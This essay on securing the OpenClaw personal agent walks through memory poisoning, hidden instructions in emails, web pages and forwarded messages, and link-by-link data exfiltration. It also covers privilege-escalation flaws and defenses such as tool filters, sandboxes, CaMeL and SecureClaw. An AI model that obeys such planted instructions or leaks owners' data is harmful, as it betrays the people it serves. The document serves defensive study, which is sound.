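### Gradual changes to what the agent remembers

Wang, Ba and colleagues describe a related danger in which someone gets a rule, not just a false fact, into an agent's long-term memory. The agent may then apply the rule to new tasks long after the original message is gone.

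In February 2026, Lakera's *Memory poisoning instruction drift from Discord chat to reverse shell* reported a test in which the company's researchers sent a series of Discord messages to an agent with long-lived memory and a shell. Repeated exchanges, rather than any single message, changed what the agent remembered as normal, until it ran a command that gave the testers remote access to the machine. Lakera sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that such attacks work.

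A single blunt instruction can be much easier to catch. In ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, the writer used a throwaway account to email himself a fake delivery notice containing a hidden instruction. The model spotted it on the first try. This was one person's small test, and his setup differed from Lakera's, so the two results can't show how much harder one attack is to catch than the other. A simple explanation consistent with both is that a model can recognize an order in an email as suspicious but has less to react to when each message looks ordinary and it has already saved the earlier ones as its own notes.

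*Your Agent, Their Asset*, a paper from the UCSC-VLAA research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested how an agent behaves once such a note exists. The researchers altered the agent's skills, the files that define its identity, or its stored knowledge, one kind at a time, then gave it a harmful request in a later session. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time without the alteration and 64% to 74% with it, according to Failure First's summary of the paper. In the example on the project page, the false note arrives as a user's request to add something to `MEMORY.md`, so these rates measure the effect of a bad note and give little indication of how easily a stranger could plant one.

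The heartbeat checklist used to be a file, `HEARTBEAT.md`, that the agent could edit. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw*, by the security vendor HiddenLayer, describes an attack that used this file to persist. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to add an attacker's instructions to the file, and later heartbeats then checked for further orders. By October 2026, OpenClaw had moved the checklist into the gateway's database. The agent can still replace it during a heartbeat, so owners should read it occasionally, using `openclaw cron scratch <job-id>` to print it.

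### What the remedies cost

OpenClaw has developed source labels further than any other remedy, but some useful facts come from sources the labels exclude. If the assistant finds Dana's flight number in a confirmation email, the number is tool output, and a strict rule keeps it out of long-term memory. Dana can vouch for the number by telling the assistant to remember it. That is reasonable for a flight number, but she may also repeat something she read in the club chat without checking it, and it would then count as hers because the label shows only who supplied a claim. OpenClaw cautions that its check on promotion doesn't protect the agent from every poisoning attack.

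The labels also let users remove notes later. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on August 25, sets out two controls. One stops material from chosen sources, such as an email connector or a particular person, from entering long-term memory automatically. The other, `openclaw memory forget`, removes notes that came from chosen sessions. If Dana discovers that the club chat has added false dates to her notes, she can delete what the gateway traced to that chat and keep the rest.

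Both controls have a large gap, because the agent can edit its memory files directly. The plan states that excluding a source doesn't stop such edits during the excluded session. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance* also warns that neither control erases everything. The original conversation stays, as do any copies outside OpenClaw. Other developers haven't solved this either. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* (September 2026) lists shared memory, deletion and access control among the subjects researchers are still working on.

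A useful review before saving would have to show Dana each proposed note and where it came from, because users in the HEARTBEAT study asked the agent to save without knowing what was on the list. Even then, most owners would probably tire of approving notes one by one, as people do with other routine prompts, and start accepting them unread. OpenClaw offers a weaker check, a diary called `DREAMS.md` where she can read afterwards what dreaming has done. She could also turn off dreaming and the flush, and save facts only by naming them ("remember that Dad's tablet is the small one"), but then the assistant would lose whatever she had forgotten to mention once compaction shortened the conversation.

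Separate memories for separate audiences would protect Dana's privacy better than either labels or review. A source label can help the assistant decide whether to trust a note, but it doesn't keep a true note from the wrong person. The appointment in Dana's notes came from Dana, so it would have the most trusted label. To keep it from Sam, she needs a rule about who may read it, or a second agent with its own workspace. Some memory plugins can receive the intended audience along with each note, but the built-in flush writes to a file in the shared workspace. With two agents, Dana would have to tell both that the dinner had moved. That seems tolerable for her and her brother, but a couple who run a household through one assistant would lose much of the reason to have it.

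Dana loses the least by isolating background runs, since an inbox check rarely needs the morning's conversation. Turning on `isolatedSession` also makes heartbeats cheaper. The main drawback is that the assistant may remind her about something she has already dealt with in chat. She can also give each scheduled job its own session, unless the job depends on what she has said.

Isolation protects only the transcript, however. A heartbeat in a new session can still edit `MEMORY.md` if it has the tools, and the next session will load the edited file. Dana can prevent this by running the checks in a sandbox with read-only access to the workspace. This also makes OpenClaw skip the automatic flush. The assistant could then tell her that a colleague recommends a certain software version, but it couldn't add the recommendation to its notes.

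## Matching tools to the origin of a request

A heartbeat without write tools can't change Dana's notes, and requests from people can be limited in the same way. By default, an OpenClaw agent has the same tools no matter who messages it, so Sam can ask for nearly anything that Dana can.

Before the model runs, the gateway has determined which channel and group a message came from, who sent it, which session it joins and which agent will answer. Dana can use any of these facts to limit the tools available in that run. This protects her better than telling the model to be careful with Sam, because no wording can get the model to use a tool that isn't available.

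### Which rule wins

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, as of November 2026, describes eight filters. The gateway applies them in this order:

1. The tool profile, a ready-made list such as `coding` or `messaging`.
2. A profile for the model's provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.
3. The global lists of allowed and denied tools.
4. The global lists for the model's provider.
5. The agent's own lists.
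6. The agent's lists for the model's provider.
7. The sandbox lists, which apply only if the run is in a sandbox.
8. The lists for subagents, the helpers that an agent starts.

The provider rules depend on which provider's model answers, so they can't be used to give Dana and Sam different tools. Dana can do that with each agent's tool lists by sending Sam's messages to a different agent.

A tool has to pass every filter, so no later filter can restore a tool that an earlier one removed. A denial always overrides a permission, and a list of allowed tools blocks everything it omits. If the global list denies `exec`, the tool that runs shell commands, an agent whose own list allows `exec` still doesn't get it.

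An agent's profile, by contrast, replaces the global one, so it can be broader. The hardened configuration that OpenClaw published in July 2026 sets the `messaging` profile and also denies shell, file and automation tools globally. OpenClaw then advises owners to re-enable tools for each trusted agent. If Dana copied this configuration, the November rules would let her give her own agent a wider profile, but the global denials would still apply to it. To give her agent those tools, she would have to move the denials to the agents she wants to restrict.

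If an allowlist leaves a run with no tools, the gateway stops the run before sending anything to the model. An owner who lists only a tool whose plugin isn't running therefore gets an error instead of an assistant that chats normally but has no tools.

### Rules for one group or one person

Owners can also restrict tools in a channel's group settings. As of October 2026, OpenClaw looks for a matching rule in this order and uses the most specific one:

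1. A rule for this sender in this group.
2. A rule for the whole group.
3. A default rule for this sender in all groups.
4. A default rule for all groups.

Suppose Dana denies `exec` in all groups, then adds a rule for the club chat that denies only `write`. If the club's rule replaces the default, as this order implies, the members can use `exec` again. OpenClaw's Telegram example repeats the denial of `exec` in the rule for one group, which is consistent with replacement. It also lets one person in that group use `exec`, but such an exception shouldn't override a denial in the global or agent lists.

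A per-sender rule can identify someone by account ID, phone number, username or display name. Any rule that gives a person extra tools should use the account ID, for the same reason that allowlists should.

OpenClaw describes these per-sender rules for groups, so they don't cover Sam's private messages. For those, Dana can set up a second agent and write a rule that routes messages from Sam's number to it. In OpenClaw's example, a `family` agent runs in a container and can read files and send messages only in the current conversation, while the `main` agent keeps all its tools. The drawback, as with separate memories, is that Dana has to tell both agents about a change of plan.

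According to Anthropic, when a member who has connected a Claude account sends Claude Tag a private message, the request runs under that member's own account. This is close to Hardy's remedy because the permission comes from the person who asks. Dana's assistant, by contrast, has only her accounts to work with, so when Sam makes a request, it can only take tools away.

### Sandboxed sessions and commands on the host

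OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, as of November 2026, describes three sandbox modes. In `off` mode, tools normally run directly on the host, the machine where the gateway runs. The `all` mode sandboxes every session, and `non-main` sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. With `non-main`, an owner can keep full access in her private chat while group requests run in a sandbox.

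Where Sam's private messages run under `non-main` depends partly on the session scope. If he has his own session, it isn't the main one, so the gateway should sandbox it. If he shares Dana's, it runs on the host, according to the October documentation. But the gateway also computes a separate policy key for direct messages from outside, which could change the result. Dana can check with `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints the settings that apply to a session.

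By default, tools inside a sandbox can access a separate folder instead of the agent's workspace. Dana can add one folder of her own, such as photos she wants to share with the club, and make it read-only.

Elevated mode lets `exec` leave an ordinary sandbox and run on the host. One setting turns it on or off, and another lists the senders who may use it on each channel. It doesn't add tools, so it can't restore `exec` to a run that lacks it. The command `/elevated full` can also skip approval prompts for the rest of the session, so Sam shouldn't be on the list of allowed senders.

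### Slash commands and owner-only tools

The gateway handles slash commands in its own code, so it can check the sender before running them. Without a separate list of command users, OpenClaw accepts commands from anyone the channel has admitted, and an asterisk in the channel's allowlist lets everyone use commands.

Only command owners can use certain commands, such as `/activation`, which can turn off a group's mention gate. `/diagnostics` and `/export-trajectory` are also reserved for owners. If Dana uses either in the club chat, the gateway sends the result to her privately and posts only a short acknowledgement in the group.

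The `/exec` command sets how shell commands run, such as whether they need approval. It doesn't control who has the `exec` tool, so if Sam loses access to `/exec` but his runs include the tool, he can still ask the assistant in ordinary English to run a shell command.

OpenClaw also reserves certain tools for the owner. According to its *Tool and agent permissions*, as of October 2026, these include `gateway`, which can read the configuration and install updates. The configuration may contain secrets, and an update changes the program for everyone. In the July documentation, non-owners also couldn't use `cron`, the scheduling tool, regardless of the owner's configuration. The October page describes `cron` as sensitive but explicitly reserves only `gateway`. If the July restriction still applies, Sam can't schedule a weekly search of Dana's mail. The October page recommends denying both tools,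 and those that start or message other sessions, to any agent that handles untrusted content. Dana can deny them to Sam's agent without losing anything.

The gateway chooses tools according to who sent the current request, even if the transcript contains messages from other people. If Dana, the owner, shares a session with Sam, his request doesn't get her owner-only tools just because she wrote a minute earlier. But when Dana writes next, her tools are available while Sam's messages are still in the context, so his text could influence a run that has more access than he does.

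### One request from three people

Suppose Dana, Sam and a club member each send the assistant the message "send me the file with the tax return." The tax return is in Dana's documents folder, outside the agent's workspace. If Dana has admitted all three and restricted nothing, each of them can get the file.

Now suppose Dana routes Sam's private messages to a `family` agent that is limited to `read` and `message` and always runs in a sandbox. She leaves the club on her `main` agent, which has no sandbox. She lets the members use it but adds a group rule that denies `exec` and `write`. Assume that both agents start with six tools (`exec`, `read`, `write`, `message`, `cron` and `gateway`) and that `cron` is still owner-only.

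| Step | Dana, in private | Sam, in private | Club member, in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and global lists | All six | All six | All six |
| Agent's lists | All six | `read`, `message` | All six |
| Group rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | `read`, `message`, `cron`, `gateway` |
| Owner-only check | All six | `read`, `message` | `read`, `message` |
| Sandbox | None | Same tools, in a separate folder | None |
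| Can the run open the tax return? | Yes | Not unless Dana has shared it with the sandbox | Yes |

OpenClaw's eight filters don't include the group rule or the owner-only check, but it doesn't matter here when those two run, because each step only removes tools.

Sam and the club member end up with the same two tools, but only the club member can get the tax return. Sam's `read` tool is limited to the sandbox folder, while the club's runs on the host and, by default, can open files outside the workspace. Dana blocked the shell because it could print any of her files, but the club's `read` tool can open the same ones. Denying `message` as well would stop the model from attaching the file, but it could still copy the figures into its ordinary reply, which the gateway posts to the group.

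The same gap exists in other agents. In guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont explains that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Dana would also leave a gap if she denied `write` but allowed `exec`. A shell command could still change her files, because OpenClaw's tool policy checks the tool's name and doesn't examine what a command does.

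Dana has several ways to protect the tax return from the club. She could run the group in a sandbox. She could also turn on `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`, which confines the file tools to the workspace, but members could still read the assistant's notes, which are stored there. Or she could deny the whole filesystem group of tools, but OpenClaw puts its `pdf` tool in the media group, so she would have to test whether that tool could still open the return. Listing the tools the club may use is safer than listing the ones it may not, because if the list contains only `message`, she doesn't have to think of every tool that can open a file, and a tool added in the next release stays blocked.

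A per-sender rule could give Dana her full set of tools when she writes in the club chat, but the assistant would then post the tax return where everyone in the chat could see it. For private files, she is better off if the group's restrictions apply to her too.

### Approval prompts sent over chat

OpenClaw can ask a person before it runs a command on the host, but by default it doesn't. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists `full` as the default security setting on the host and `off` as the default for asking, so any run that has `exec` can use it without a prompt. The documentation for version 2026.5.7 called the same default "YOLO mode". The project intends this default as a convenience for a single trusted operator. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* gives the opposite default for a product that keeps its settings in the same OpenClaw file. That product blocks every host command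 until the owner lists the ones to allow.

The OpenClaw default is defensible when the owner is the only user, since people tire of routine approval prompts and a long job would stall if it needed her approval while she was asleep. The argument is weaker once Sam can also start runs on her agent, but approving his pairing request doesn't change the setting.

If Dana sets the mode to `ask`, the agent can run the commands on its list and needs approval for anything else. In `auto` mode, an automatic reviewer can allow a command once, refuse it, or ask a person.

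An approval covers one precise action. The gateway records the command with its arguments, the working directory, the environment and the program that will run. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record that file, and it won't run the command if the file changes after approval. Otherwise someone could show Dana a harmless script and replace it before it ran. If OpenClaw can't identify a single file to check, it doesn't run the command under an approval. Once approved, a command can do whatever its file permissions allow, so Dana still has to understand what she is approving.

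Dana can allow a command once or always. If she chooses always, the agent's saved approvals will include that exact command and directory. If she permanently allows a command that prints her tax return, and Sam uses the same agent, his request could apparently run it without a prompt. In a scheduled job, a permanent approval covers only one command in that job, and it stops working if anyone edits what the job does. OpenClaw could in principle tie ordinary approvals to the requester in the same way, but it describes approvals as protection against accidents, not as a boundary between users.

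Who may answer an approval prompt depends on the channel. On Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw accepts decisions only from a list of approvers, which can be drawn from the command owners. On Slack, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and similar services, people can by default approve a request in the chat where it began, under that channel's usual authorization rules. Someone who may use commands there could apparently request an action and then approve it. OpenClaw doesn't require the requester to be an approver, which is useful for Sam, but if he is one, a prompt does little to restrain him.

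The reply must include the ID of a pending request, so an unrelated "yes" in the chat can't approve anything. Requests expire after 30 minutes by default. On Telegram, prompts go to the approvers' private chats unless the owner changes this. Private chats are better because a prompt in the club chat would show all the members the command, including any file names in it.

Dana may also lack the information she needs to decide. OpenClaw's description of the approval panel on a Mac lists the command, the directory, the agent and the host, but not the person whose message led to the request. If she and Sam share an agent, she may have to open the chat to find out who asked. These prompts cover only shell commands and some plugin actions, so Dana gets no prompt when the club member's run opens the tax return with `read`.

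Approval prompts sent to the same app as ordinary requests also don't protect Dana if someone steals her unlocked phone. With NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, the owner can chat with the agent over Telegram but reviews blocked network requests in a terminal program, according to the company's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026). This is safer, but it is inconvenient for someone who uses the assistant mainly because she is away from her computer.

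### Three flaws in how OpenClaw tracked authority

A rule about the requester works only if it still applies when the system makes a change. One message can lead to several internal calls, and the gateway has enough authority to carry out any of them. If the gateway loses or ignores the limits on the original request, it becomes a confused deputy. OpenClaw fixed three such flaws between February and April 2026.

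The oldest flaw affected private messages from non-owners. In versions up to 2026.2.17, someone like Sam could reach some of the gateway's owner-only actions through a particular sequence of tool calls, according to OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026). Some internal calls used broad default permissions instead of the minimum for each action. The owner-only check also relied on tool names, and not every code path applied it consistently. In 2026.2.19, the developers moved the check into one shared place and marked `cron`, `gateway` and the WhatsApp login tool as owner-only. They also added tests that check that each of the gateway's core actions has a defined permission. OSV rates the flaw only 4.8, partly because it required an admitted sender and didn't by itself let that person run code. That requirement does little to protect an owner who admits her brother but doesn't want him to administer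 her assistant.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a flaw in how the gateway enforced the permissions, called scopes, of programs that connect to it, such as dashboards. A program with the `operator.write` scope can send chat messages, but it needs `operator.admin` to change the configuration. The gateway correctly refused when a program with only `operator.write` tried to change the allowlists directly. But the program could also send the `/allowlist` command as a chat message. The gateway marked that message as coming from someone authorized to use commands, so the code behind `/allowlist` saved the change.

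OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* explains that the program's scopes were passed along with the message, but the code that saved the allowlist never checked them. The developers had already added that check to the `/config` and `/plugins` commands but not to `/allowlist`. The advisory recommends requiring `operator.admin` immediately before the change, and version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw. OSV rates it 7.1, higher than the first, which seems right because its effects could last. If someone had used a dashboard to add a number to Dana's allowlist, it would have stayed there after she disconnected the dashboard.

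The developers had fixed a similar problem with approvals in version 2026.2.2. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, a program with `operator.write` could answer approval prompts by sending `/approve` in chat, although answering them directly required a separate permission. The gateway passed the chat decision on through a privileged internal client without checking the original program's permissions.

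The last of the three flaws let the model itself change some security settings. At the time, the `gateway` tool could change OpenClaw's configuration, and a guard was supposed to stop the model from using it on security settings. The guard relied on a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand, and the list fell behind as they added new settings. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* describes a repair in version 2026.4.20, after the guard had failed to cover the sandbox policy and the gateway's login settings, among others. Other gaps remained, including settings that affect how commands run and where credentials go.

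In version 2026.4.23, the developers reversed the rule, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). The guard now allowed the model to change only a few settings for prompts, models and the mention gate. Forgetting to update a list of permitted settings creates an inconvenience that somebody will report, rather than the security hole created by forgetting to update a list of forbidden ones. A short list of allowed tools is preferable for the club for the same reason.

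In each case, a request gained authority as it passed through the program. Sam's message reached an action reserved for Dana, a dashboard's chat message changed a setting reserved for administrators, and text the model had read could change settings reserved for a person. To prevent this, the gateway has to preserve a request's origin through every internal call. Preserving it isn't enough, as the `/allowlist` flaw shows, so the code that makes the final change also has to check it.

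As of October 2026, OpenClaw applies this principle to some delegated work. If a group or sender rule restricts a request, any helper the agent starts for it has the same restrictions. For example, if a club member's run can't use `exec`, a helper started from that run shouldn't be able to use it either. The agent also can't use a restricted request to start a session with another agent. A queued request keeps its restrictions even if someone with more access writes while it waits.

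The model's access to settings is a harder problem. By October, the `gateway` tool could no longer change the configuration. The agent instead requests changes through a separate tool, `openclaw`, which supports a fixed set of operations and applies the permissions of the run that made the request. Runs with restricted permissions need a person's approval, but runs with full access, the default, can make permitted changes without it. If a web page misleads the model while it is working for Dana, the model's request for a change has her permissions. A check on the requester would correctly identify Dana, even though she never asked for the change.

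## Untrusted text that arrives through permitted channels

A request from Dana can include text she didn't write. She might ask for a summary of a stranger's email, or reply to a club member's message with "put this in my calendar." Sam might forward a message that has been going around his group chats. In each case, the gateway correctly admits Dana or Sam and starts the run, but it has checked only who made the request.

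Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an attack hidden in a "Good morning" message that people forward on WhatsApp or Signal. An attacker who isn't on Dana's allowlist can still reach her assistant if Sam, who is on it, forwards the message. An OpenClaw user reports a similar route in the forum thread *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, tracing an apparent injection to email forwarded into Telegram.

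### What the model sees when Dana quotes someone

In OpenClaw, the allowlists and the mention gate control trigger authorization, which determines who can start a run. A separate setting, `contextVisibility`, controls what surrounding text the channel adds to the request. That text can include the message someone is replying to, earlier messages in the group or thread, and details of forwarded messages.

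Suppose Dana is the only person in `groupAllowFrom` for the club chat, and three messages appear there:

1. Lena writes that the picnic has moved to the 14th.
2. Omar writes that any assistant reading the chat should send him Dana's contacts.
3. Dana replies to Lena's message, mentions the assistant and writes "put this in my calendar."

Lena and Omar can't start a run, but the gateway keeps their messages as possible context for Dana's.

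| Setting | Dana's request | Lena's message, which Dana quoted | Omar's message, from the chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` (default as of October 2026) | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| `allowlist_quote` | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| `allowlist` | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |

Under `allowlist`, the model can't resolve what "this" refers to, so Dana has to type the date herself. `allowlist_quote` works better here because Dana chose Lena's message by replying to it, whereas Omar's was only nearby. However, `allowlist_quote` still lets in a quoted message that Dana hasn't read to the end.

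The default is useful when Dana asks what everyone decided about the picnic, because the assistant can answer only if it sees messages from people who aren't on her list. If she never asks such questions, she can choose a narrower setting for one channel, one account or the whole gateway. She can also set `historyLimit` to 0, which removes the chat history.

OpenClaw says that WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and the other channels that collect this context apply the setting. The setting filters by sender, so it is only as selective as the list of allowed senders. If Dana lets every club member use the assistant, Omar's message passes under all three settings. The setting doesn't filter what an allowed sender writes, so a stranger's text that Sam pastes into his own message still reaches the model. It also doesn't filter the emails and web pages that tools retrieve.

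Under `all`, Omar's message reaches a run that has Dana's tools, although he couldn't have started any run himself.

### Channel details, log headers and folder names

Some text reaches the model without being anybody's message. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories of this kind:

- The gateway put information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, the part of the context that normally holds the operator's instructions.
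- Headers from the logs of Sentry, an error-tracking service, entered the context unchanged.
- The name attached to a link appeared as part of the agent's memory.
- Parts of file paths, such as folder names, entered the description of the agent's workspace.

The developers had treated all four as plain information. That is reasonable in most software, which doesn't interpret a folder's name as an instruction. But a language model can follow an instruction anywhere in its context, so a person who can name a folder, a link or a channel may be able to instruct the assistant.

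The Slack case seems the worst of the four because the gateway put text in the system prompt that its operator may not have written. A model has good reason to trust its system prompt more than an email. Filtering by sender wouldn't help with a folder name, which has no sender. The safer rule is to treat every field that an outsider can edit as external text, including fields that people rarely read.

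### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A misleading instruction does little harm if the assistant can't act on it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can put text before such an agent may be able to make it find the data and send it out.

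Dana's assistant has all three. It can read her documents and mail, strangers can email her, and it can send messages. Her mail account alone would be enough, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers, and sends mail. Because of ambient access, a run that starts by summarizing this morning's mail can also open the tax return and send it to an address in one of the emails.

Removing any one of the three stops this theft, but each removal costs her something different.

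**Private data.** Dana could use a second agent, with no access to her mail or documents, to read web pages and the club chat. An injected instruction to send the tax return would fail because the agent couldn't open it. The agent also couldn't find the tablet receipt. It could still do some damage, such as posting nonsense to the club under the assistant's name.

To keep out untrusted content, the user could turn off mail, web access and group chats, and use the assistant only with files they wrote themselves. This is the hardest of the three restrictions to maintain, because calendar invitations and downloaded documents also contain other people's text, and a note in long-term memory may have come from either. Turning off email also removes one of the main reasons to have the assistant.

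To limit the ways data can leave, Dana could let the assistant read everything but reply only to her. She would have to remove the `message` tool and the ability to send mail. She would also have to remove the shell and the browser, because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. She would then have to forward the receipt to Sam herself. According to Willison, even a link in the reply can leak data if the user clicks it.

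In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that an assistant's ability to send data out is usually easier to remove than its access to private data or its exposure to untrusted text. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which became available to many ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules and doesn't rely on a model to recognize an attack. An injection can still make an answer wrong, but it has fewer ways to send out the user's data.

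Designers can easily overlook one of the ways private data can leave an assistant. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so a hostile page couldn't make it put private data into an address the attacker chose. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the sequence of links that Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on those pages. In another case from Willison's collection, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them.

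As a compromise, Dana could let the assistant send messages only to herself and Sam. It then couldn't send the tax return to a stranger, although an injected instruction might still make it send Sam her doctor's letter. The three-part test covers only theft. A malicious email could also cause the assistant to delete her photos without sending anything, so she has to restrict destructive tools separately.

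### Marking external text

OpenClaw puts boundary markers around fetched pages, emails and text from attachments, and labels their source as external. In most cases it also adds a security notice. The markers help the model distinguish an email from the request to summarize it.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a second step for people who run their own models. A model receives a conversation as one text, in which reserved character sequences mark where each system, user or assistant turn begins. Some model servers treat these sequences as genuine even when they appear in the middle of an email, so an attacker could make part of the email look like a new turn from Dana. OpenClaw removes the common sequences from external text before the model receives it. OpenAI and Anthropic do similar cleaning on their own servers.

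Removing the sequences reliably fixes that one flaw because ordinary code does it. The boundary markers are weaker because they are just more text for the model to consider, and it can still follow instructions placed between them. According to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*, this is why the project's own threat model rates the remaining risk from fetched content as high.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) gives rough attack success rates from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send unauthorized mail. About 30% to 60% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and about 15% succeeded with spotlighting, a technique for marking external text. The first range covers two models and the second figure only one, so marking may not explain the whole difference. Both models are also old now. Still,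 if about 15% of attacks succeed despite marking, an inbox that anyone can write to needs other defenses too.

Owners can turn the wrapping off for webhooks, Gmail and scheduled jobs with the `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting. OpenClaw recommends this only for brief, narrowly limited debugging.

### A reader without tools

A stronger defense gives the untrusted text to a model that can't act on it. Dana could have one agent summarize her mail and a second agent, which has the tools, work only from those summaries. If someone emails a request for the tax return, the first agent can't open or send it.

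Cheng and Tsao, of Trend Micro's TrendAI Lab, tested this in OpenClaw. They gave a single agent running gpt-5-mini 22,899 different emails that had worked in the original challenge. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and they then tested those 649 against three defenses.

| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that first turns each email into structured fields | 92 (14.18%) |
| A reader and a separate agent that can send mail | 2 (0.31%) |
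| Both | 0 |

Separating the tools provided most of the protection. The structured fields (sender, subject, summary and action items) removed much of the persuasive wording, but one agent still both read the email and had the tool for sending mail.

The researchers chose the 649 attacks because each had succeeded once. A model's responses vary, so some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defense. This slightly exaggerates the improvement, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 649 to 2. A more serious limitation is that nobody adapted the attacks to the new design. OpenClaw notes that adaptive attackers have beaten state-of-the-art defenses more than 80% of the time in published tests.

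Material from the injections also reached 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full setup. The second agent didn't act on it in this test, but the task was only to summarize mail, which never required sending anything. Dana wants her assistant to act on what it reads. If an email falsely claims that Sam has a new address, the reader may pass that on as an ordinary fact, and the second agent may send the receipt there. Cheng and Tsao didn't measure how much useful work the split prevents.

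OpenClaw's Gmail webhook gives each email its own session, but the agent in that session keeps its normal tools and workspace. OpenClaw therefore recommends sending untrusted mail to a dedicated reader agent with its own restrictions, which the owner has to set up. The owner also has to limit what the reader can send to the main agent, because agents can message one another by default as of September 2026. A reader that can send any text could pass on a prompt injection word for word.

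### Tracking where each value came from

The false address gets past the reader because the summary doesn't show which facts came from the email. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps that information with every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For Dana's request to find the tablet receipt and send it to Sam, the steps would be:

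1. A privileged model reads only Dana's request and writes a short program: search the mail, extract the receipt, send it to Sam. It never sees the emails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail search and attaches a tag to each result, recording where the result came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model without tools picks the receipt out of the emails. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable and gives it the appropriate tag.
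4. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the action, its arguments and their tags to a policy. The policy is a small function that allows or refuses the action.

An instruction in an email can't change the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading any email. It can only change the value of a variable. If Dana had asked the assistant to send the receipt to whatever address Sam gave in his latest email, the address would carry a tag showing that it came from an email, and a policy could block the assistant from sending anything there.

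The policy has to distinguish the recipient from the content. A useful rule would let the assistant send content from an email but not take the recipient from one. Dana named Sam, so the assistant could send him the receipt. A rule against sending anything derived from email would be less useful because it would block the receipt, which came from Dana's inbox.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that controls network access. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL also checks where the data came from. The paper also criticizes CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove that no information escapes.

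Tags also can't show whether a value is correct. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that tracking where arguments come from can catch an untrusted value but may miss a misreading of a tool's output. For example, if the quarantined model picks the wrong receipt, the tag will still correctly record where the value came from.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a long job can do most of its work and then fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps, including every branch, and tests that map against written rules. One of them is:

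`AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)`

`AG` means "at every step on every possible path." The rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the plan sends a direct message.

In the paper's example, a plan reads a channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the messages, and then writes to that address. CaMeLoT ranks sources in four levels: trusted, user, untrusted, and output from the quarantined model. A value calculated from several others gets the least trusted of their levels. Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so the plan breaks the rule. The checker reports the path that fails, and the planner can try to write a better plan, such as one that takes the address from a trusted source.

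CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it can't determine how many times a loop will run and so allows for every possibility. It also needs a plan written in advance. That works for the receipt, but it would be awkward for an open-ended request such as "deal with my inbox," where the next step depends on what the assistant has just read.

### What protection costs in useful work

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the clearest figures for both security and lost work. In its system, a gateway stores private data and gives the model an unpredictable reference ID and a short summary instead. Only one trusted program, the executor, can send messages or take other outside actions.

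With Dana's receipt, the model would see the ID and details such as the shop, product and price. It would propose sending that ID to Sam. The gateway would add who was asking and in which session, and a policy engine would approve or refuse exactly that request. The approval would include a keyed code calculated from the full request, much like the signature on a webhook. If the model later changed the recipient, the code would no longer match and the executor would refuse to send. The executor would replace the ID with the real receipt only after these checks.

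Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. SecureClaw reduced the share of successful attacks from 31.48% to 0.64%, or four of 629. But the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 60.82% compared with 70.10% without the defense, a drop of roughly one in eight. During attacks, the protected agent completed 56.60% of its real tasks and the unprotected one 47.22%, presumably because the planted instructions disrupted its work less often.

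SecureClaw reduced the share of cases with a leak from 93.95% to 3.23% on AgentLeak, a benchmark for private data escaping through replies, memory and messages between agents. Despite its name, SecureClaw was tested on general benchmarks with gpt-4o-mini, an older model, so its results don't predict rates for a current OpenClaw installation. The design also depends on someone correctly identifying which data is private, and it can't stop an action that the policy allows but Dana didn't want.

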